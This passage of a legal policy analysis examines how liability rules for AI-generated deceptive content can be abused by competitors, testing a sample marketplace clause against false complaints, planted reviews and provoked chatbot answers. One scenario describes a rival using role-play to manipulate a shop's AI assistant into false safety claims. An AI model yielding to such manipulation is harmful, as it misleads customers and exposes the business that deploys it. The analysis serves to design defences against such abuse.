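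Some appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, are more flexible when a company files a series of lawsuits. They ask whether it filed them without regard to their merits, and may treat the series as a sham even if a few had some merit. That would help against bulk litigation, but not against one carefully prepared case. A drafter who opens a new claim to competitors should therefore include a defense for planted and provoked violations in the same law, rather than rely on antitrust law to punish abuse afterwards.

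### Candidates as competitors: California's AB 2655

California's AB 2655 gave a similar right to political rivals. The law, passed in 2024, required platforms with at least one million California users to let people report deceptive deepfakes about candidates and elections, and to respond within 36 hours. Platforms had to remove some of the material and label the rest. Candidates, elected officials and election officials who disagreed with a platform's response could ask a court to order compliance.

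The law provided for court orders but not damages, so nobody could make money from it directly. But a campaign could still benefit from getting an opponent's damaging video removed a week before the vote. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), the district court counted at least 866 people who qualified as candidates in the 2026 elections.

X, the video platform Rumble, the satire site The Babylon Bee and others challenged California's AB 2655. On August 5, 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) then barred the state's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing it against services that Section 230 covers, such as Facebook and YouTube. The bar ends if a higher court vacates the judgment. The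 order binds only those two officials, but a platform sued by a candidate could also raise Section 230 as a defense.

California appealed. It argues that the law doesn't treat platforms as publishers, because they have no discretion over whether to remove a deepfake that meets the definition. X Corp. replies that platforms still have to judge whether a video meets the definition and can be sued if someone thinks they judged wrongly. X has the stronger practical point, since a rival's complaint will usually be about that judgment. X filed its brief in March 2026, and the appeal appears to have been still undecided in early December.

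Judge Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. A drafter could avoid Section 230 by allowing lawsuits only against whoever made the deepfake, but the free-speech problem would remain. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking another new law on election deepfakes (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

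### Leaving enforcement to public authorities

Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the state's AI act, so competitors cannot sue under it. A public authority does not compete with the defendant for customers. It can quietly drop a weak complaint, order a company to produce records that a competitor should not see, and retest a chatbot's answers before accusing anyone.

However, a public agency can handle only a limited number of cases. An agency with ten investigators who each work 1,600 hours a year could investigate 400 cases a year if each took 40 hours. If it received 10,000 complaints that year, it would leave 96% uninvestigated, including most of those from honest competitors.

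Rivals can exploit this shortage through the agency's complaint portal. If somebody sends another 10,000 AI-written complaints and the agency picks cases at random, an honest complaint's chance of being investigated falls from 4% to 2%. If the agency instead investigates the companies with the most complaints, whoever sends the 10,000 chooses the target. A high number of complaints may be weak evidence of wrongdoing. The Dog Book, for example, alleged that people reported its pages more than 400 times for sexual content. An agency should group complaints by the facts they contain, and treat a thousand letters without a checkable fact as one weak complaint.

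Public enforcers can also have rivals. Most American states elect their attorneys general, who may gain votes by suing an unpopular company or lose donors by suing a friendly one. The conflict was more direct under California's AB 2655, which let the attorney general enforce protections that also covered candidates for that office. Enforcement priorities also change with governments. The FTC brought its case against the writing tool Rytr under one administration and set the order aside under the next. The safest response for a drafter is to require the agency to publish its criteria for choosing cases and its reasons for closing them.

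### Screening claims before they reach the target

A law can also let private parties sue but require a public body to examine their claims first. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the U.S. Copyright Office, has worked this way since June 2022. It hears disputes worth up to $30,000, including claims about false takedown notices. Its staff check each claim before the claimant may serve it on the other party.

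Copyright Claims Board's *CCB Statistics and FAQs* (2026) shows what had happened to the 1,920 claims filed by March 2026.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Dismissed after the initial check | 787 |
| Dismissed because the claimant did not file valid proof of delivery | 272 |
| The target opted out | 168 |
| Settled | 155 |
| Withdrawn, settlement unknown | 154 |
| Decided after both sides took part | 25 |
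| Decided by default | 22 |

About half of these outcomes were dismissals at the initial check, so the targets did not have to answer. That does not mean half of the claims were abusive, since two-thirds of claimants represent themselves and many fill in the forms badly. In R Street Institute's *Coalition raises concerns about the effectiveness of the Copyright Claims Board*, critics reported that bad faith and refused copyright registrations together accounted for only 4% of dismissals. They considered the many claims that failed to make out a case weak, which is fair, but weak claims are not evidence of dishonesty.

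The Board also limits filings in a twelve-month period to 30 claims per claimant, 40 per lawyer and 80 per law firm. If the Board finds that a party acted in bad faith twice in a year, it bars that party from filing for the next twelve months. With a limit of 30, the sender of the German letters in the example would earn 30 × 160 = €4,800 instead of €160,000.

In its February *CASE Act Report* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that abuse of the Copyright Claims Board had not been significant. The office had little outside evidence for this, since only one of the 23 public comments came from a party to a case. In *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* (2026), an EFF article published on December 1, Trendacosta warned that copyright trolls, who use claims mainly to extract payments, had a new tactic involving the Board. She notes that targets can opt out "in theory", but they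 depend on instructions that they are supposed to receive.

A target has 60 days to opt out after receiving the claim. A target who does nothing can lose by default, so Harvard University's *Client advisory copyright claims board* tells recipients never to ignore a genuine notice. Yet the U.S. Copyright Office acknowledges that the Copyright Claims Board generally has to accept the address a claimant gives for an individual and can do little more than confirm that the address exists. A dishonest claimant could therefore give a real address where the target doesn't live and win by default, although the Board requires evidence before it decides.

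There were only 22 default decisions in almost four years, so direct losses have probably been small. Nobody knows how many of the 155 settlements were payments by frightened people with a good defense. The screening also does not cover demand letters sent outside the Board. In 2026, according to EFF, the law firm Higbee & Associates demanded money from May First, a nonprofit web host, over a news agency's photograph that a May First member had posted and already removed. The firm gave up after EFF's lawyers stepped in, but American copyright law allows awards of up to $150,000 per work, and many recipients would rather pay than risk that.

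Screening protects targets best when the law also requires anyone demanding money to register the claim first. The screeners should confirm the target's address from a source other than the claimant. If the target doesn't respond, it should lose only the disputed material until somebody has reached it. Screening can also be slow. Contested cases at the Board last more than 600 days on average, so a screening body for AI deception would need a deadline of perhaps two weeks, after which the claimant could go ahead without its approval.

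California uses a lighter version for Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals. A private enforcer must notify the attorney general and the company 60 days before suing and certify that it has consulted an expert. If a public prosecutor takes over the case, the private enforcer cannot proceed. This costs the state less than checking every claim, but the enforcer keeps a quarter of any civil penalty, and companies have long complained about people who send notices to obtain settlements. A drafter can borrow the notice and certificate but leave out the enforcer's share of the penalty.

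### Separating the right to stop from the right to collect

The German reform suggests more generally that a competitor can be a useful enforcer without receiving any money beyond its own proven loss, because ending the deception already helps it.

| Material | Who may ask a court to stop it | Who may collect money |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake | The person depicted or a public authority | The person depicted, for the harm; the state, for fines |
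| False product claim | A competitor, a listed association or a public authority | Customers and competitors, for proven losses; the state, for fines |
| Fake reviews | The same, and a seller whom a rival has framed | The framed seller, for its losses; the state, for fines |

Under this division, the rival that spent $300 on planted reviews could no longer collect the $5,000 award. It could still gain if an injunction closed the shop, so the court should order the reviews removed but leave the shop open unless the plaintiff shows that the shop commissioned them.

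A rival could also get around any limit on competitors' lawsuits by paying a customer to sue. A court can check for this at the start by asking who carries the financial risk, as under the UWG. Plaintiffs should have to disclose who is funding the case and whether the funder competes with the defendant. A competitor may have good reason to fund a customer's lawsuit over an unsafe heater, but if it hides its role, the court should dismiss the case and make the competitor pay the defendant's costs.

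## A sample clause, tested and redrafted

A legislator in a hurry might propose this rule for online marketplaces:

> A host that displays AI-generated deceptive material is liable for $10,000 per item unless it removes the item within 24 hours of a complaint.

The clause lets anyone complain anonymously and without evidence, and it gives the seller no way to get lawful material restored. It does not specify who collects the $10,000, so the tests below assume that the state does.

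### The test case

Suppose a heater shop sells through a marketplace and runs an AI shopping assistant on its own website. A competing seller wants its customers. All figures are illustrative.

| What goes offline | The rival gains per day | The company deciding loses per day |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's best-selling heater listing | $80 | $10 (marketplace's commission) |
| The whole shop | $200 | $25 (marketplace's commission) |
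| The shopping assistant | $30 | $40 (shop's profit) |

The clause has no procedure for restoring content, so anything taken offline stays offline for 30 days. Whoever decides on a complaint first estimates the chance that it is right. AI-written complaints look plausible but never certain, so suppose these estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 80%. If removal makes financial sense above 20%, for example, the complaint succeeds three times in four. The results come from the earlier formulas for the adversary's gain and the host's removal threshold.

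### Three attacks on the naive clause

In the first attack, the rival spends $50 on a false complaint that the photographs of the best-selling heater are deceptive AI images. Removing a lawful listing costs the marketplace 30 × $10 = $300, and keeping an unlawful one costs $10,000. The marketplace therefore removes the listing if the complaint has more than a 300 / 10,300 = 2.9% chance of being right. The complaint succeeds 96.4% of the time, so the rival gains 0.964 × 30 × 80 − 50 = $2,260 on average.

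In the second, the rival spends $300 planting fake five-star reviews on the shop's page and reports them. The marketplace deletes the reviews and must decide whether to keep the shop. If the shop bought the reviews, it will probably buy more. Suppose the marketplace would then miss one 24-hour deadline on average. It suspends the shop if the chance that the shop bought the reviews exceeds 750 / 10,750 = 7.0%. The rival gains 0.913 × 30 × 200 − 300 = $5,180.

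In the third, the rival spends $100 on an evening of role-play that gets the shopping assistant to make twenty false claims about safety tests. The shop's website displayed the answers, so a court might treat the shop as a host. The assistant writes a new answer every time, so the shop can be sure of complying only if it switches the assistant off. With $200,000 at stake, it does that if its chance of losing in court exceeds 1,200 / 201,200 = 0.6%, and the rival gains 0.993 × 30 × 30 − 100 = $790. If complainants collected the fines, the rival could get up to $200,000 from the same evening.

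### Six changes, one at a time

The first change requires knowledge of the specific item:

> A host is liable only if it knows that an item is deceptive, or deliberately avoids finding out, and keeps displaying it. A complaint gives a host this knowledge only if it contains facts that let a careful reviewer recognize the deception without a long investigation.

The first sentence resembles the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which as introduced would make a host liable only if it has received a valid notice or court order or has willfully avoided receiving one. The act also provides that voluntarily using removal tools does not by itself prove knowledge, and a drafter should copy that too. The act is still only a bill, and on September 30 Senator Ted Cruz blocked a deepfake bill from Marsha Blackburn, one of the act's sponsors, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow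 Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The redraft also drops the words "AI-generated", because a reviewer usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a review.

Suppose a wrong refusal now leads to the fine only one time in ten, so its expected cost is $1,000. The marketplace then removes the heater listing only if the complaint has more than a 23% chance of being right, and the rival's gain from a false complaint drops to $1,660. Planting reviews works as well as before, because the complaint about them is accurate and easy to check. Provoking answers no longer works, because the shop did not know about them when the assistant wrote them and nobody displays them any more. The shop therefore keeps the assistant on, and the rival loses its $100.

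The second change requires a business to prove its identity before it can complain, and to declare whether it competes with the seller. If a usable company identity costs the rival $150, each attack earns $150 less, which would not stop anybody. Honest complainants have to go through the same check. If each check costs the marketplace $5, a thousand new complainants a month cost it $5,000.

Third, the marketplace must restore a listing within one business day of a counter-notice from a seller it has identified. The heater listing is then offline for about two days, and the rival loses $40 on one false complaint. But the rival has already paid for its identity and can complain again whenever the listing returns. If it complains fifteen times in a month, it earns $1,440, almost as much as before.

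Quick restoration also makes the marketplace less careful. A mistaken removal now costs it $20 instead of $300, so its threshold for removing a listing falls from 23% to 2%. It will take down more lawful listings, each for much less time.

Under China's E-Commerce Law, a marketplace forwards the seller's reply to the complainant and restores the listing if it hears of no lawsuit or official complaint within 15 days, according to the English version in FAOLEX, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's legal database. With that longer wait, a single false complaint would still earn the rival about $800. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court lets a seller who faces irreparable harm ask a court for urgent restoration, according to China Justice Observer, but a small shop would need a lawyer for that.

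Soon after the Chinese law took effect, K&L Gates' *Border Patrol* (2019) reported fears that dishonest sellers would widely abuse counter-notices. The redraft therefore lets the marketplace hold a seller's payments and keep possibly dangerous products hidden while it investigates.

The fourth change penalizes repeated false complaints. After a complainant's second false complaint within twelve months, the marketplace stops processing that complainant's complaints for six months, and the complainant owes the seller $5,000 or twice the seller's loss, whichever is greater. If the seller manages to collect one time in five, a second complaint would earn the rival about $106 and cost it an expected $1,000. The rival would therefore not file a second complaint, and the first alone loses money.

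None of these changes has touched the planted reviews, which still earn $5,030. The fifth does:

> A host may penalize a seller for material on the seller's page only if evidence other than the material's location connects the seller to it. The host must check its account records before deciding. Nobody is liable for an AI system's output that another person obtained by supplying the falsehood or by getting around reasonable safeguards.

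The marketplace still deletes the reviews, but it now needs evidence linking the shop to them, such as a payment or a shared device, before it suspends the shop. If it wrongly finds such a link in 4% of cases, the rival loses $210. Anyone who plants material, or instructs someone else to, must compensate the seller for its losses.

Two existing laws can strengthen this defense. Article 62 of the Chinese E-Commerce Law makes a business liable if it loses, alters or hides its records and a court therefore can't establish the facts. A marketplace that deleted its login records would face the same consequence here. Texas's AI act lets a defendant who believes in good faith that it broke no rule ask for an expedited hearing, according to the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). A similar right would help a shop that has to decide whether to switch off its assistant.

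The defense will also protect guilty sellers whom the marketplace cannot connect to the reviews, though they will still lose the reviews.

The sixth change lets a regulator fine the marketplace only if the regulator has written to it about the item and the marketplace has not removed the item within two business days. If the marketplace misses that deadline one time in a hundred, a wrong refusal costs it $100 on average, and its threshold for removing the heater listing rises from 2% to 17%.

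The table shows the rival's gain as each change is added to the previous ones. The figure in brackets is the chance of guilt above which the marketplace removes the listing or suspends the shop, or the shop switches off its assistant.

| Clause | False complaint | Planted reviews | Provoked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $2,260 (2.9%) | $5,180 (7.0%) | $790 (0.6%) |
| + Knowledge of the item | $1,660 (23%) | $5,180 (7.0%) | −$100 (never) |
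| + Verified complainants | $1,510 (23%) | $5,030 (7.0%) | −$250 (never) |
| + Quick restoration | $1,440 (2%) | $5,030 (7.0%) | −$250 (never) |
| + Sanction for repeated false complaints | −$40 (2%) | $5,030 (7.0%) | −$250 (never) |
| + Defense for planted and provoked material | −$40 (2%) | −$210 (needs a link) | −$250 (never) |
| + Removal before any fine | −$70 (17%) | −$210 (needs a link) | −$250 (never) |

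### Which changes do the most

These results depend on the order of the changes, because some work only in combination. The next table shows each change added to the naive clause on its own.

| Only change | False complaint | Planted reviews | Provoked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the item | $1,660 | $5,180 | −$100 |
| Verified complainants | $2,110 | $5,030 | $640 |
| Quick restoration | $1,640 | $5,180 | $790 |
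| Sanction for repeated false complaints | $2,260 | $5,180 | $790 |
| Defense for planted and provoked material | $2,260 | −$60 | −$60 |
| Removal before any fine | $100 | −$300 | $380 |

The sanction for repeated false complaints does nothing on its own, because under the naive clause the rival needs to complain only once. Verification on its own only adds a cost. But if a drafter removed verification from the finished clause, the rival could file each of its fifteen complaints under a new name, and its false complaints would earn it $1,150 instead of losing it $70. A law should therefore include verification, restoration and the sanction together or not at all.

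Giving the host a chance to remove content before any fine achieves the most with the least drafting. It seems to add little in the finished clause only because the shop in the example is small. Suppose taking down a listing is worth $1,000 a day to the rival, and the listing earns the marketplace $125 a day in commission. With the first five changes, one false complaint earns the rival $1,300. With this sixth change, the marketplace risks little by defending a valuable customer, and the rival's gain falls to about $10. A dishonest host would also like this change best.

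### A deepfake victim

Suppose a seller on the marketplace offers prints of an AI-generated nude image of a real teacher. The redrafted clause gives her little protection. The seller has labeled the prints "AI-generated", so arguably they deceive nobody. If the marketplace removes them anyway, the seller can have them restored within one business day. If it ignores her complaint, it owes nothing until a regulator writes to it. Using the earlier figure of $5,000 a day for a sexual deepfake, a two-week wait would do her $70,000 of harm.

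The TAKE IT DOWN Act may not help, since a marketplace could argue that it primarily sells goods and so is not covered. The clause therefore needs its own rule for intimate images. The marketplace must hide the image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown, who needs to provide only a working email address or telephone number. Labeling the image does not remove this duty, and the NO FAKES bill treats disclaimers the same way.

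Automatic restoration and the chance to remove content before a fine should not apply to these images. To have one restored, the seller should have to prove that the person shown agreed to its publication, not just its creation. The criminal provisions of the U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act make the same distinction.

This rule puts the full $10,000 at stake again, so a host that loses $20 by hiding a lawful image will hide anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being unlawful. Latham & Watkins already gives platforms similar advice about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, telling them to "err on the side of removing potentially unlawful deepfakes" unless the content is clearly lawful. Such caution is acceptable for intimate images, and the rival can't easily exploit it against a heater.

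A deepfake of a doctor recommending the heater, by contrast, deceives shoppers, so the ordinary rules can apply. But the doctor should be able to complain with the same light identity check as the teacher.

### A host that ignores complaints

Suppose another marketplace answers no complaints and carries 1,000 deceptive listings that each earn it $10 a day, or $300,000 a month in total. The regulator has time to write to the marketplace about only 20 of them. The marketplace removes those 20 and owes nothing. The sixth change therefore makes ignoring complaints the most profitable policy.

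The remedy is to give a host the chance to remove an item before being fined only if it answered the complaint on time and with specific reasons. A host that ignored a well-supported complaint would immediately owe $10,000 for that item. Thirty such fines a month, or 3% of the listings, would cancel the $300,000. Honest hosts would keep the 17% threshold, so the rival would still lose $70 on a false complaint.

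The NO FAKES bill separates careful hosts from careless ones more sharply. A host that made a good-faith effort to comply would owe $25,000 per work, or the victim's actual losses plus any related profits, if that total is higher. For a host that made no such effort, the fixed amount could reach $750,000. A host that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages.

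If the regulator samples a host's refusals and keeps finding the same uninformative letter, that host should also lose the chance to remove items before being fined.

### A developer whose defense is "a user did it"

Suppose customers ask the shopping assistant "Is this heater safe?" and one in every 100 answers cites a safety certificate that doesn't exist. The company that runs the assistant replies that a user typed the prompt, but under the redraft it doesn't need that excuse, because it never knew about any particular answer. The first change, which protected the shop from the rival, protects this company equally well.

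The NO FAKES bill solves only part of the problem. It exempts companies that offer tools capable of making digital replicas, unless the tool is primarily designed to copy specific people without permission, has only limited commercial value beyond that, or is marketed for that purpose. This test works reasonably well for voice-cloning apps, but it would exempt every shopping assistant, since nobody designs or advertises one to invent certificates.

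For AI systems, the clause should require knowledge of a fault instead of knowledge of the item. The complainant sends the full log, and an independent tester runs ordinary customer questions 300 times, enough to catch a fault this common. The company then has ten business days to repair the fault. All answers caused by one fault count as one item.

The company can still use the defense for provoked output, unless the falsehood also appears in answers to ordinary questions or the output came from a use that the company advertised or built into its settings.

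This change gives the rival back a little of its power. Suppose the shop has a one-in-twenty chance of missing the repair deadline, so its expected fine is $500. The shop then switches the assistant off only if the tester is more than 71% likely to confirm the fault. The rival now loses $140 instead of $250. A customer whom the assistant misleads before anybody reports the fault still gets nothing from this clause, so the drafter should leave existing consumer claims in place.

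### The final clause

1. **Liability.** A host is liable for a fine of up to $10,000 per item if it knows that an item is deceptive, or deliberately avoids finding out, and keeps displaying it. Voluntary moderation does not by itself prove knowledge.
2. **Complaints.** A complaint gives a host knowledge only if it contains facts that let a careful reviewer recognize the deception without a long investigation. A business that complains must prove its identity, state what it checked and declare whether it competes with the seller or acts for a competitor. A person shown in the material needs only a working email address or telephone number.
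3. **Answers.** The host must answer within five business days, with specific reasons, and must tell the seller what the complaint alleges. It may hear the seller before removing an ordinary listing. The deadline pauses if complaints arrive in unusual numbers.
4. **Restoration.** The host must restore an item within one business day of a counter-notice from a seller it has identified, unless the complainant supplies new evidence or the product may be dangerous. It may hold the seller's payments while it investigates.
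5. **False complaints.** On a second false complaint within twelve months, the host must stop processing a business's complaints for six months, and the business owes the seller the greater of $5,000 and twice the seller's loss. A complainant who forges evidence or impersonates somebody owes this on the first complaint, and so does whoever hired the complainant.
6. **Planted material.** A host may penalize a seller only if evidence other than the item's location connects the seller to it. The host must keep and check its account records. Anyone who plants material, or instructs another person to, owes the target's losses.
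7. **AI systems.** A company that offers an AI system is liable if the system adds a false fact in answer to ordinary questions and the company does not repair the fault within ten business days of a complaint with a full log. One fault counts as one item. The company is not liable for output that a person obtained by supplying the falsehood or getting around reasonable safeguards, unless it advertised or configured the system for that use.
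8. **Removal before a fine.** A regulator may fine a host that answered the complaint under subsection 3 only if the host fails to remove the item within two business days of the regulator's notice.
9. **Intimate images.** A host must hide an intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown, whether or not it carries a label. Subsections 4, 5 and 8 do not apply, except that an impostor owes the penalty in subsection 5. The host may restore the image only on evidence that the person agreed to its publication.

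The redraft has more than 400 words, up from 24 in the naive clause. A small marketplace would need a summary and a standard complaint form, and the regulator should supply both.

### A checklist for any draft

1. Which fact triggers liability, and can a stranger create that fact alone?
2. Does the rule depend on something nobody can check, such as whether AI wrote a review?
3. What does a host lose by wrongly keeping an item, and what does it lose by wrongly removing one? If the removal threshold comes out below about 5%, expect the host to remove nearly everything that people report.
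4. For how many days can a false complaint keep lawful material offline, and what is each day worth to a competitor?
5. Can a complaint about one item cost the target its whole account?
6. Can an accuser collect more than its own losses?
7. Can anybody find the person who sent a false complaint?
8. If the material is unlawful but a rival planted it, who holds the records that would show this, and does the law make them look?
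9. Can one person increase the fine by repeating a prompt or uploading more copies?
10. What does a frightened victim without a lawyer have to do on a Saturday, and what happens by Monday?
11. What does a host pay if it ignores every complaint?
12. How would the worst company in the market use each defense?

A drafter should answer questions 3 and 4 with numbers, even rough ones, because a clause that looks balanced can still produce a threshold of 0.6%.

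### Figures that would show abuse early

The parameters in these tests are guesses, and after a year of enforcement a regulator could replace most of them with data. Existing laws offer a partial model for collecting it. Articles 15 and 24 of the DSA require online platforms to report how many suspensions they impose, the median time they take to act on notices, and how often they reverse their decisions after a complaint. Article 44 of China's E-Commerce Law goes further by requiring marketplaces to publish the notices they receive, the sellers' replies and the outcomes. Publishing every notice would expose victims and show attackers which wording works, so it would be safer to publish totals and give only vetted researchers the full records.

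Neither law requires reporting of the two figures most relevant to competitors, which are the number of complaints they file and the number of planted violations that hosts find.

| Figure | How to count it | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | Restored items as a share of removals, by type of complaint | A much higher rate for one type of complaint or one group of senders |
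| Complaints per sender | Treat accounts that share a device, payment card or address as one sender | A new sender with many complaints against a single shop |
| Complaints by competitors | Declared competitors, plus those the host discovers later | A high reversal rate, or many competitors who did not declare themselves |
| Time to restoration | The median, and the time that the slowest tenth exceed | In the example, a false complaint pays again at about four days |
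| Planted cases found | Cases found, and the number of account checks behind them | No cases found because the host made few checks |

An overall reversal rate can hide the abuse. Suppose a marketplace removes 10,000 items a month and later restores 300 of them, or 3%. If competitors complained about 300 of the removed items and 60 of those were restored, the reversal rate for competitors' complaints is 20%, against 2.5% for everyone else's.

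The reversal rate also leaves out sellers who never appeal. A regulator can correct for this by drawing 200 removals at random each quarter and having independent reviewers examine them. If 20 were wrong, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. The same reviewers could check a sample of refusals to see whether hosts are leaving real victims without help.
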